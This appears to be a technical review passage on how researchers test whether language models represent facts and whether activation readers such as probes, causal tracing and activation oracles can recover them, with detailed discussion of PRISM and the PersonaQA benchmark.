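### Facts that the battery wrongly rejects

A strict battery also rejects facts that the model has but expresses unreliably. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gives some idea of how many. It counts a fact as encoded if the model, after reading the source text up to that point, can complete the fact or answer a question about it at least once. It counts a fact as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions about it, two in each direction. By these standards, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 Wikipedia facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first and 11% to 12% with reasoning.

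Not all of these failures are errors in the battery. A model that has only memorized the source text would pass the encoding test, as Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography models probably would. The requirement to answer in reverse also rejects facts that a model can recall when given the subject. But if a model has a fact in its weights and can't recall it when asked, the fact may be missing from the activations for that question, in which case leaving it out of the reader's answer key would be correct.

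A model's chance of passing depends heavily on the passing rule. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* collects eight responses to each question and requires more than half to be correct. Under this rule, a model that is right 80% of the time on each of the four questions would pass all four about 79% of the time. If the rule required all 32 responses to be correct, the model would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts.

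In the most extreme cases, a model seems to know a fact that it never states. *Inside-Out* trained a linear probe to tell from a model's activations whether an answer was correct. For 9% of questions, the probe rated the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Any behavioral test that requires the model to state the answer would count these facts as unknown. However, the probe read activations from a question with the answer already attached, so the model may only have recognized the answer. Activations from the question alone might not contain it. Some correct answers could also have ranked first by chance, especially where there were few wrong candidates.

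A battery that wrongly rejects facts can make a reader look better, just as dropping obscure subjects can, if the facts that a model expresses unreliably are also harder to read. Suppose the model represents 700 facts and expresses 500 of them reliably. The reader reports 440 of those 500 and 120 of the other 200, so it misses 140 of the 700, a true gap of 20%. If the battery removes the 200 unreliable facts along with every unearned answer, the key contains only represented facts, but the reader misses just 60 of the remaining 500, a gap of 12%.

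A researcher can reduce the problems caused by filtering by grading facts according to how well the model appears to know them, instead of discarding some, and reporting the reader's gap for each grade. If the gap grows steadily from highly known to weakly known facts, either the reader is less accurate on weaker representations or the lower grades contain more guesses. It also helps to compare the reader's gap on the filtered key with its gap on the original key. For the reader with an apparent gap of 42.5% on a key with 300 correct answers that did not rest on knowledge, the true gap of 20% would lie between the two. For the oracle that shared the model's heuristics and had an apparent gap of 17%, both would be too low.

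## Internal evidence of recall, heuristics and guessing

Behavioral tests use only what a model writes. A researcher with access to the activations can also check whether the model computes "Sweden" differently when it recalls Lindgren's birthplace than when it guesses. Saynova and colleagues looked for such differences in GPT-2 XL and in the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. They first collected examples of each kind of answer, using a method they call PRISM.

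### How PRISM sorts answers

PRISM applies three criteria to a prompt and a model's prediction:

1. **Fact completion.** The prompt gives a subject and a relation, and the prediction is the right type of thing, such as a place when the prompt is about a birthplace.
2. **Confidence.** The prediction is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt.
3. **No heuristics.** No cue in the wording explains the prediction, and the model has probably memorized the fact.

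To check the third, the researchers used filters for the heuristics that Poerner, Cao and their colleagues had described. They treated a fact as probably memorized if its subject scored above 1,000 on Wikipedia page views for 2019. The criteria give four scenarios:

| Scenario | Source of the prompts | Example from GPT-2 XL | Prompts for GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modeling | Wikipedia sentences that don't call for a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" | 1,000 |
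| Guesswork | Obscure real subjects, with a prediction that appears for only one paraphrase | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" | 3,282 |
| Heuristics recall | Invented subjects, with a confident prediction that one filter explains | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" | 8,352 |
| Exact fact recall | Well-known real subjects, with a confident and correct prediction that no filter explains | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 1,322 |

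The 1,322 recall prompts cover only 191 facts, because each fact appears in several paraphrases. The Llama 2 models recalled about 600 facts each.

Only the recall predictions have to be correct. Sonar Kollektiv comes from Berlin, and an invented person has no citizenship. The scenarios therefore also differ in how well known their subjects are, so internal differences between them could partly reflect whether the model recognizes the name.

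The page-view threshold is also the same for all three models. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references depends on a model's size and how often the topic appears in training text, and that larger models recall rarer topics. So a single threshold is unlikely to suit both GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and a model nearly nine times its size.

### The 1,209 "known" facts

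Saynova and colleagues applied their filters to the 1,209 prompts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They flagged 510 of the completions as likely to rest on heuristics, mostly because the prompt favored the answer whatever the subject. With another test, they found about 365 prompts whose subjects were too obscure for the model to have memorized the fact. The two groups share 172 prompts, and only 478 prompts passed both tests.

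These figures don't show how many facts GPT-2 XL got right without knowing them. The name filter flags an answer if it is among the model's top ten guesses from the name alone. The filter flagged 175 of the 205 items about people that it could check, but the model probably knew some of those facts. On the other hand, CounterFact has only one prompt per fact, so the researchers couldn't test for confidence, and some of the 478 may be guesses.

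Some items are clearly unsuitable. Eight contain the word "not", as in "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", which GPT-2 XL completed with "French". The dataset counts this as GPT-2 XL knowing what language he used.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find which activations matter for a fact. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

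1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one saved activation back, then let the model continue.

If restoring that activation brings "Seattle" back, it carries information that the answer depends on. The share of the lost probability that returns is

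$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, if the probability of "Seattle" falls from 60% to 10% and one activation brings it back to 35%, that activation recovers half of the loss.

Researchers can also restore only part of a layer's output. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward part, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately.

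On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 points on average. Restoring only the feed-forward output at that token brought back at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention output. Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

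They found another peak in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. This is unsurprising, because by then the model has nearly finished computing its next word, whatever method it used.

Both peaks also appear in other kinds of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found them in four models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) replaced the subject with another, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, instead of adding noise. This keeps the corrupted activations closer to those the model normally computes.

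Saynova and colleagues traced the PRISM scenarios separately and found a clear peak in the middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token only for exact recall. For guesswork and generic text, the decisive activations were in late layers at the last prompt token. Heuristic answers had no sharp peak anywhere, though the last subject token mattered more for them than for generic text.

Corrupting the subject is informative even without the restored run, because a model that can produce the answer without the subject is not recalling a fact about that subject. For 22 of the 1,209 CounterFact items, the noise made the correct answer more likely, and the filters had linked 18 of these to a prompt that favors one answer. For example, the prediction is always "Islam" for one prompt about a subject's religion.

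### Why a mixture looks like recall

Saynova and colleagues then traced 330 recall prompts, 340 heuristic prompts and 330 guesses together. The averages showed the same pattern as the original study, with the peak at the last subject token, although 67% of the prompts were not recall prompts.

One reason is that averaging gives more weight to confident answers. Suppose noise lowers the probability of a recalled answer from 60% to 10% and the probability of a guess from 6% to 2%. An activation that recovers half the loss adds 25 percentage points for the recalled answer but only 2 for the guess, so the average mostly reflects recall. Averaging the share of the loss recovered instead, which weights every prompt equally, weakened the peak but didn't remove it.

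The heuristic answers have no strong peak, so they lower the average without moving its highest point. The guesses add a late peak at the last token, which also appears in the original results. That peak was much smaller for pure recall, so the classic two-peak pattern may partly result from combining different kinds of answer.

Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not prove the original studies used such a mixture. But it means that a researcher can't validate an answer key by tracing all its answers and finding the recall pattern on average, because that pattern could appear even if most of the answers came from guesses and heuristics.

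### Cutting attention to the subject

Whereas causal tracing finds where information is located in a model, attention knockout, introduced in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), tests where it travels. The researcher stops the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens for several consecutive layers (nine in GPT-2 XL) and measures how much the answer's probability falls.

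Cutting attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Cutting attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that the model first gathers facts about the subject at the last token of its name, then passes the relation to the end of the prompt and extracts the matching fact from the subject. They had kept only correct predictions and had not checked how the model arrived at them.

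The PRISM scenarios again gave different results. Cutting attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. The original 60% lies between the figures for recall and guesswork, so it may be an average over both. Cutting attention to the other words lowered the probability by 15% to 45% for recall and by about 50% for guesswork and generic text.

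The 40% drop means that guesses depend on the subject. A model that doesn't represent where Sonar Kollektiv started can still use cues in the name to guess.

For heuristic answers, cutting attention to the subject had almost no effect overall. It raised the probability of answers that the prompt favors and slightly lowered the probability of answers based on a person's name. The drop is surprisingly small, since a model that infers "Japan" from the name Hirashima Hideyoshi has to get information from the name. But the knockout blocks only the direct path from the name to the last token, and the cue could already have reached the words in between, so the small drop doesn't rule out a heuristic based on the name.

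### Classifying single answers

These patterns are averages, but an answer key has to classify each answer. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify the scenario from a prompt's causal-tracing results at three tokens. It was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The classifier recognized generic text most easily, but generic text doesn't belong in an answer key. For GPT-2 XL, it labeled 180 of 250 recall prompts as recall, along with 28 of 250 heuristic prompts and 15 of 250 guesses. Suppose a researcher used it to filter the earlier key of 1,000 correct answers, which had 700 represented facts, 200 answers inferred from names and 100 guesses. At these rates, it would keep 504, 22 and 6 of them, respectively. The share inferred from names or guessed would fall from 30% to about 5%, compared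 with 24% after the paraphrase test in the earlier example.

The classifier would probably do worse on a real key. It learned to distinguish famous, obscure and invented subjects, while the correct answers in a key may all concern real people of similar fame. Also, the recall prompts for GPT-2 XL came from 191 facts. If paraphrases of one fact ended up in both the training and test sets, the accuracy is too high.

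Saynova and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested only models that write from left to right and prompts that begin with the subject. Their filters can show that a heuristic was available but not that the model used it. The filters also miss some heuristics. For GPT-2 XL, they left 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects unexplained. One was that "Nina Schopenhauer" works in philosophy, presumably because she shares a surname with the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer.

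The patterns also changed with the probability of the prediction, and the last token mattered more for the lowest-probability predictions. Some of the apparent difference between recall and guessing may therefore be a difference in confidence, which a researcher could measure without causal tracing.

### Newer models

Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average change for correct answers, they classified the wrong answer as driven by an association with the subject. Llama 3 8B gave 1,406 such answers and 7,381 that depended less on the subject.

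They then trained probes to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. They scored the probes by how often they ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama 3 8B, the probes scored 0.91 to 0.93 against wrong answers that didn't depend on the subject, but only 0.58 to 0.69 against wrong answers driven by an association.

When a model wrongly names Chicago as Obama's birthplace, its computation looks much like recall. An internal sign of recall can therefore show that the model has stored something about the subject, but not that it has linked the answer to the right relation. Cheang and colleagues also treated every correct answer as recall, so they did not separate out lucky guesses.

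The location of recall may also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied causal tracing to models from several families. Early feed-forward outputs at the last subject token mattered most in GPT and Llama models, while early attention outputs mattered more in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

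Choe and colleagues' tests gave conflicting results at first. Restoring the attention outputs in the Qwen models had a large effect, but keeping those outputs corrupted while restoring everything else at the same token barely reduced the effect. Setting the attention outputs to zero then supported the finding that attention mattered. Like earlier researchers, Choe and colleagues used only prompts that each model completed correctly, so the models may also differ in how often they recalled the answer. Many activation readers target Qwen models, and a researcher who looked for the GPT-2 pattern in a Qwen model could wrongly conclude that the model had not recalled a fact.

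### What probes need as controls

A linear probe, which seems simpler than causal tracing, may find "born in Sweden" in the activation at "Lindgren" even if the fact is not represented there, because the probe is itself trained and may have learned the answer during that training.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a test for how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorizing labels. The researcher gives each word a fixed random label and trains a second probe of the same kind on those labels. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's. For birthplaces, each person would get a random country, and the test would use new sentences about the same people. If the probes score 70% on real countries and 65% on random ones, most of the first probe's accuracy could come from memorizing which country goes with which name.

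A probe that appears successful may do no better than a control. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes using probes on six models to predict the colors of objects. In one Llama model, the correct color was among the probe's top ten predictions 82% of the time, but the control probe reached 88%. There were only about eight colors, so a probe could score well just by learning which labels occur.

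But low selectivity doesn't prove that the information is absent. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity on two grammatical properties because the random labels depended only on the word, which is very easy to read from activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read an untrained model's activations, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe's ability to memorize.

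An untrained model is a useful control for probes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that a probe can extract a lot of information even from random features. An untrained model has never learned where anyone was born, but its activations still reflect the spelling of names. If a probe on those activations predicts birthplaces well, it is probably using the spelling, and a probe on the trained model could do the same.

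A stricter control shuffles labels only among similar cases. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels among activations at the same token position to check that its probes weren't just detecting position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat their controls. For birthplaces, a researcher could shuffle countries among people whose names sound alike. A probe that beats this control must be using more than the sound of the name.

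Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly need a control for question difficulty. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict one model's correctness from another model's activations. In most comparisons, these probes did about as well as probes trained on the model's own activations. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe could succeed by recognizing easy questions. On factual questions where the models differed in correctness, probes trained on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question.

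### Readable but not used

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information can be read from a model's activations, not that the model's output depends on it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to find the correct option in a model's activations and another to find the option the model would choose. Both options could be read from the same activations, but they often differed.

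In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied when information readable from a model's activations begins to affect its answer. They asked Qwen 2.5 3B questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and compared its activations with those for a country on another continent. They used the difference to find a direction that indicated which country the question was about. They then reversed the part of the activation along that direction and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

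The direction could be read from early layers, but changing it there had no detectable effect on the answer. Changing it began to affect the answer in later layers, while the model was still forming its answer. This is good evidence that being able to read information from a layer does not show that the model uses it there. However, the experiment changed only the last token, so the model could have fetched the country's name again from an earlier token, which would also explain the early result. The layers where the change mattered also varied by model, and in a related experiment Llama had no sustained range of such layers.

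*Steerable but Not Decodable* reports cases in which changing a model's activations steered it toward a task, although probes could not read the task from those activations.

### Using one reader to grade another

Suppose a researcher wants to test an activation oracle on Lindgren's birthplace but no longer trusts the model's correct answer as evidence that the model represents it. They train a linear probe, which predicts "Sweden" from the activation, and add the fact to the answer key. The oracle then fails to report it. This counts as a miss only if the probe was right, and the probe can misread activations too. If it learned to associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden, the oracle may have been right to leave the birthplace out.

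If both readers fail to find the fact, the researcher drops it from the key, although the model may represent it in a form that neither can read. *Excess Separability* warns that a failed linear probe shows only that a property isn't linearly readable at the chosen layer and token. Scoring against a key made this way measures how well the oracle agrees with the probe. Adding readers doesn't help if they share a weakness, such as detecting only the model's next word.

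PRISM has a similar problem because Saynova and colleagues trained its classifier on labels they had assigned using behavioral tests and page views. The classifier's accuracy shows that the labels correspond to internal differences, but not that every example labeled "recall" is recall. A researcher who uses the classifier to certify an answer key still relies partly on those tests and page views.

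Cheang and colleagues acknowledge circularity in one of their results. They used attention to the subject to divide wrong answers into two groups, so the groups were bound to differ in how much that attention mattered. Their evidence from corrupting the activations at the subject and the last token depends less on this grouping.

### When interventions break the circle

An intervention can avoid the problem of relying on a probe or oracle, because its outcome is the target model's own answer. Suppose a researcher takes the activation at "Lindgren" and inserts it at the end of the name in "Haruki Murakami was born in". If the answer changes from "Japan" to "Sweden", the inserted activation must carry something that leads the model to "Sweden".

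If a researcher inserts the activation for Astrid Lindgren's name into a prompt about a person's country of birth and the model answers "Sweden", the model could still be relying on how Swedish the name sounds. The researcher can repeat the test with an invented author whose name also sounds Swedish. If the model still answers "Sweden", the first result isn't evidence that it represents Lindgren's birthplace. Asking for the town is more informative because it is harder to guess from the name. But even if the model answers "Vimmerby", it may associate Lindgren with the town without linking it to her birth, so the researcher should also insert the activation into prompts about other relations, such as where a person died.

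If the answer doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret because the model may store the fact in more than one place or retrieve it only in a later layer. The researcher may also have inserted the activation too late, after information about Murakami's name had already moved to other token positions. A failed intervention is therefore not enough reason to discount an oracle's failure to report a fact.

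An intervention also gives less independent evidence when the tool used to interpret the model's internal state determines what to change. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in their autoencoder's description, the model's new rhymes supported the original description. But such a test can't reveal plans that the description left out.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests recall without a reader. It gives the model the first token of the correct answer, lets the model write the rest, and compares the result with what the model writes after equally likely first tokens of wrong answers. The comparison can reveal facts that the model fails to recall unaided, but it doesn't show whether they were in the activations before the hint.

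### What planted facts can settle

Researchers who train a model on an invented person's biography know exactly which facts about that person were in the training data. They therefore know where the model's information came from, but not whether the model represents it at a given token. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography model could write Anya Briar Forger's employer, although their probes found no trace of the employer at her name. Invented people are more useful for establishing that a fact is absent, so researchers can use them to estimate $f$, a reader's hit rate on facts the model does not represent.

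A stronger design would train two copies of the model on biographies of the same invented person, who has a Swedish-sounding name. One biography would say she was born in Sweden, and the other would say Norway. An oracle that relied on her name would give the same answer for both copies. If it reported the right country for each copy from the activation at her name, before the prompt mentioned birth, it must have used information that came from the training. The oracle should be made from a copy that was not trained on either biography, so that it can't have learned the country from its own training.

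The researcher could then use an intervention to interpret the oracle's failures. If moving the activation at the person's name from the first copy to the second changes the answer from "Norway" to "Sweden", that activation contains the difference between the countries. If the oracle can't report that difference, it has missed it, and the researcher can establish this without using another reader.

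This would work only if the two copies remained similar enough for one to use the other's activations. The result might also not apply to Lindgren, because a model may represent a fact learned in a short round of extra training differently from one that appeared in many forms during its original training.

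## PersonaQA: when the model answers correctly and the reader fails

In the PersonaQA benchmark, researchers teach a target model the biographies of invented people. They then give an activation reader the activations from a prompt that contains only a person's name, and ask the reader for facts from that person's biography. In one version, the target models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but activation oracles made from open models recovered only about 14% of the facts. Either the oracles missed most of the facts in the activations, or the activations did not contain most of the facts.

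### A benchmark that readers could pass without activations

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA because an older test, feature extraction, could not show whether a reader used the activations at all. In feature extraction, the target model reads a short text about a subject, such as a New Zealand coin, and the reader has to complete a phrase such as "The official currency of".

They compared Patchscopes and a second reader, LIT, with a text-only baseline. LIT, a forerunner of the activation oracle, is a copy of the model that researchers fine-tune on questions about a chatbot's instructions. It receives the activations of every token, while Patchscopes receives only one. For Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline had the same average, but their scores differed by category:

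| Category | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product's maker | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

LIT beat the baseline on both questions about athletes, but the grading may partly explain this. An answer counted only if the right word appeared within the first 20 tokens, and an ordinary chat model often starts with a preamble. On Mistral's Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 0.68 and LIT averaged 0.61.

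Later papers use the term "text inversion" for a reader recovering the text from the activations and then answering from its own knowledge. To test whether the text could be recovered, Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the layer 15 activations for that text. The reconstruction was nearly word for word when the model was given the activations of every token. When it was given only one activation, it reproduced the structure but not the details. For example, it changed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" to "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

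They then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the questions from the full reconstructions. It averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, so text inversion could account for LIT's whole score.

### Three versions of the biographies

PersonaQA prevents this by using facts that the reader has never learned. Li and colleagues created 72 people with six attributes each: a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Two commercial models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person, about 36,000 texts, and the researchers fine-tuned the target model on them. In the test, the target is given "My name is", followed by the person's name. The reader gets the target's activations and completes a phrase such as "The favorite sport of".

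The benchmark has three versions, each with its own target model:

| Version | Example | Unearned routes it removes | Unearned routes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | Facts the reader learned about the person in its own training | Inference from the name, common answers |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | Inference from the name as well | Common answers |
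| PersonaQA-Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes zephyrball | Common answers as well | None for a reader that hasn't seen the biographies |

The last column is about the reader. A target model could still recite memorized text in any version, because it trained on 500 texts about each person. None of the questions lists options, so neither model can answer by elimination.

Li and colleagues report a score for each attribute. Averaged over the six attributes, the results for Llama are:

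| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the first version, LIT named the right country for 72% of people, twice as many as the text-only baseline. Shuffling the attributes reduced this to 3%. With Ministral as both target and reader, LIT's score for countries fell from 100% to 1%. A researcher who had run only the first version might have concluded that LIT could read planted facts.

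### Readers that answer from their own knowledge

LIT's answers about the shuffled people were mostly wrong, and they often matched the original attributes instead. Li and colleagues graded its answers about the model trained on shuffled attributes against the original ones, and LIT named the original country for 94% of people. The target model had learned that Mohammad Aziz was from France, but LIT usually gave the country his name suggested. Across all six attributes, LIT's answers matched the original attributes 40% of the time and the ones the target model had learned 4% of the time.

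This is about the most direct evidence of a shared heuristic one could get. In the gap formula, the reader's hit rate on unrepresented facts, $f$, would be about 0.94 for any country that the target had only inferred from a name.

Patchscopes seems to have done better on the shuffled version, scoring 24% on sports and 27% on board games, but it had 32 attempts at each question. When Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama 32 attempts without activations, it scored 19% on both attributes. They suggest that Patchscopes' longer answers explain the remaining difference of roughly five people out of 72. Patchscopes' results also varied between runs of the same test. Its average on feature extraction rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the test in sequence instead of in parallel.

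Readers have also relied on their own knowledge about real subjects. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested oracles on Chinese models, using topics those models censor, and found that the oracle's answers came mostly from its original training. A forum version of the study, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, adds that the oracle answered more readily without activations. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning it as an oracle had weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen. A correct answer about a censored event is therefore weak evidence that the target's activations contained the information.

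### Whether the targets had learned the facts

A score of zero on PersonaQA-Fantasy could mean that the reader failed or that the target never learned the biographies. To check, Li and colleagues had the target complete sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from". It got 86% on countries, 92% on music genres and 50% on board games, and averaged 70% across the six attributes. Llama without the extra training got 0% on all of them.

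So the target's weights held most of the facts in some form, but the check scored tokens rather than whole answers, and a model can get two thirds of "High Mountain Martini" right and still get the drink wrong. Li and colleagues also report the check only for the invented people and attributes, so we don't know what share of the shuffled facts LIT could have found. The sentences in the check also named the attribute, whereas the reader received activations from a prompt that contained only a name. A target that can finish "is from" with "Veloria" may not have retrieved Veloria by the end of "My name is Gravos Brixuna".

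Invented attributes prevent lucky guesses, but they also require the reader to produce words it has never seen, such as "Veloria", one piece at a time. The activation might hold something that only the target's own retrained layers can turn into "Veloria". A reader that could have reported "France" may therefore be unable to pass the test.

### Giving the reader the vocabulary

Li and colleagues dealt with the vocabulary problem in a second experiment. They invented 200 people, limited each attribute to at most ten values, and trained the target on all 200 people. They made new readers from a Llama that had learned the biographies of 160 of these people, then tested the readers on the other 40. They also trained linear probes on the target's activations at the end of each name.

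The readers now scored well above zero. Li and colleagues conclude that a reader may need to share the target's training data before it can report the target's knowledge. But they also ran the new readers on an ordinary Llama that had never seen the biographies:

| Reader | Target that learned the facts | Target that never saw them |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 35% | 37% |
| LIT | 24% | 27% |
| Linear probe | 25% | Not tested |

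The readers did no better when the target had the facts. This comparison is rough because the second test used names the reader had learned, so the two columns may not cover the same people. But the readers could have reached these averages without using the target's knowledge. A reader that has learned the ten possible sports can also get some answers right by guessing one of them.

The probe's 25% is a poor ceiling for what the activations contain, though later researchers cite it as a rough one. Each probe learned from 160 activations of 4,096 numbers each, which is very little for up to ten possible answers, and a better-trained probe might have found much more. Each attribute's score also has a margin of error of about 13 points because the test included 40 people. If the ten values were equally common, guessing would score 10%, so the probes probably did find some information in the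 activations at the name.

The average also includes countries, which hardly belong in the test because the target itself scored only 20% on them in this experiment. The probe's 18% on countries therefore can't be called a failure to read information the target had. On sports, the probe did fall well short of the target, scoring 25% against 97%, but the cause could be in the probe or in the activations.

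In a further test, the target read a description of a person's attributes that ended in "Their name is", and the reader had to name the person. A reader that had learned the same names with different attributes never gave the full name, but with activations from the last layers, it gave part of the name correctly in up to 14% of cases. Li and colleagues explain that the target was about to write the first name, which the reader could detect. A grader that accepted partial names would count this detection of the next word as reading a fact.

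### The replication with activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version with guidance from the original researchers because the original data were not public. They generated 100 people with culturally plausible attributes, then shuffled each attribute among them. In their example, shuffling changes Ahmed Hassan's country from Egypt to Italy and his food from koshari to jollof rice. As before, each person had 500 texts. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.3 70B on these texts and made the oracles from the original models, which had not been trained on them.

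They asked the target models and the oracles about the same attributes:

| Who answers | Type of question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | Open, such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" | Over 80% |
| Target models | Yes/no, such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?" | About 55% |
| Untrained copies of the open models, reading activations | Open | About 5% |
| Oracles for the open models | Open | About 14% |
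| Oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 | Open | 35% |

The Claude result is hard to compare with the others because its oracle was set up differently. Among other differences, training changed all of the model's weights instead of a small added set, and the oracle used activations from a single middle layer. Adding more kinds of training data made no clear difference to the Claude oracle's score, although it raised the open models' scores from 5% to 14%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Claude may have learned the biographies differently.

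The oracles' successes are easier to interpret than LIT's. An oracle that guessed from names would nearly always get the shuffled attributes wrong, and its only other source for them was the activations. The improvement from 5% to 14% is therefore good evidence that the oracles read some planted facts from the activations.

Their failures are much harder to interpret. Suppose a target answers 80% of the open questions correctly, including every question the oracle gets right. The oracle then reports 17.5% of the facts on the key and appears to miss the other 82.5%. With $f$ at 0.05, the score of the untrained copies, a good oracle that reports 80% of represented facts would get the same result if about 83% of the facts on the key were missing from the activations.

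### Whether the 80% could be unearned

Lucky guesses can't explain that many missing facts. Karvonen and colleagues mention that often only three to five people share a given value, so a guess would be right perhaps 5% of the time. By the know-or-guess formula, about 1% of the target's correct answers would then be lucky guesses. Even if guesses were right 20% of the time because some sports or countries are more common, the share would be only 6%.

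Inference from names isn't the explanation either. The shuffling was designed so that nobody kept their original attributes, so a model that answered from names would do worse than one that guessed at random. The shuffling may not have been perfect, since Ahmed Hassan's favorite genre is Arabic pop both before and after.

Recitation is harder to rule out. Every training text came after the prompt "Name:" and the person's name, and was supposed to mention all of that person's attributes. A target asked about Maria Silva's favorite sport might answer by doing something close to continuing her biography. Karvonen and colleagues describe the open questions as matching what the models saw in training.

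However, the texts varied a great deal. They used 15 styles of biography and 20 styles of interview, and the instructions allowed the attributes in any order. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, this kind of variety made a fact readable at the person's name. But they trained their models from scratch, and a short round of fine-tuning on an already trained model may not have the same effect.

### What the yes/no questions show

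Karvonen and colleagues call the targets' knowledge brittle because accuracy fell from over 80% to about 55% when they turned the open questions into yes/no questions. They suggest that the facts may not be robustly represented in the activations, which would partly explain the oracles' failures.

The drop is large. A model that knew 80% of the facts and guessed on the rest should get 90% of yes/no questions right. A score of 55% corresponds to knowing 10% of the facts and guessing on the rest.

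But a bias toward one answer could produce the same score. Half of the questions had "Yes" as the correct answer, so a model that always answers "No" gets 50%, whatever information it has. A target that answers "Yes" to 12% of the true statements and 2% of the false ones has an accuracy of 55%, but it must have some information about which statements are true, because it is six times as likely to answer "Yes" to a true one. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the PersonaQA targets shared the default to "No" that Bauer and colleagues found in oracles.

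Shuffling could add to such a bias. The correct answer to whether Ahmed Hassan is from Italy is "Yes", but his name makes "No" more plausible. Nearly every true statement about a country has this problem. A target might answer "Italy" when asked which country he is from, and still answer "No" when asked whether he is from Italy.

The target may also have trouble combining two steps. To answer "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?" with a single word, it has to retrieve her favorite sport and compare it with hockey before it writes anything. Its training texts gave it practice in stating these facts but not in checking them. This would limit how the model can use a fact, but it wouldn't mean the model lacks the fact.

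On the yes/no questions in the same experiments, the oracles for Llama and Qwen outperformed the target models that had learned the biographies. This result counts against treating 55% as a measure of what the activations contain. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the oracles may have had access to information that the targets could not easily use in this format.

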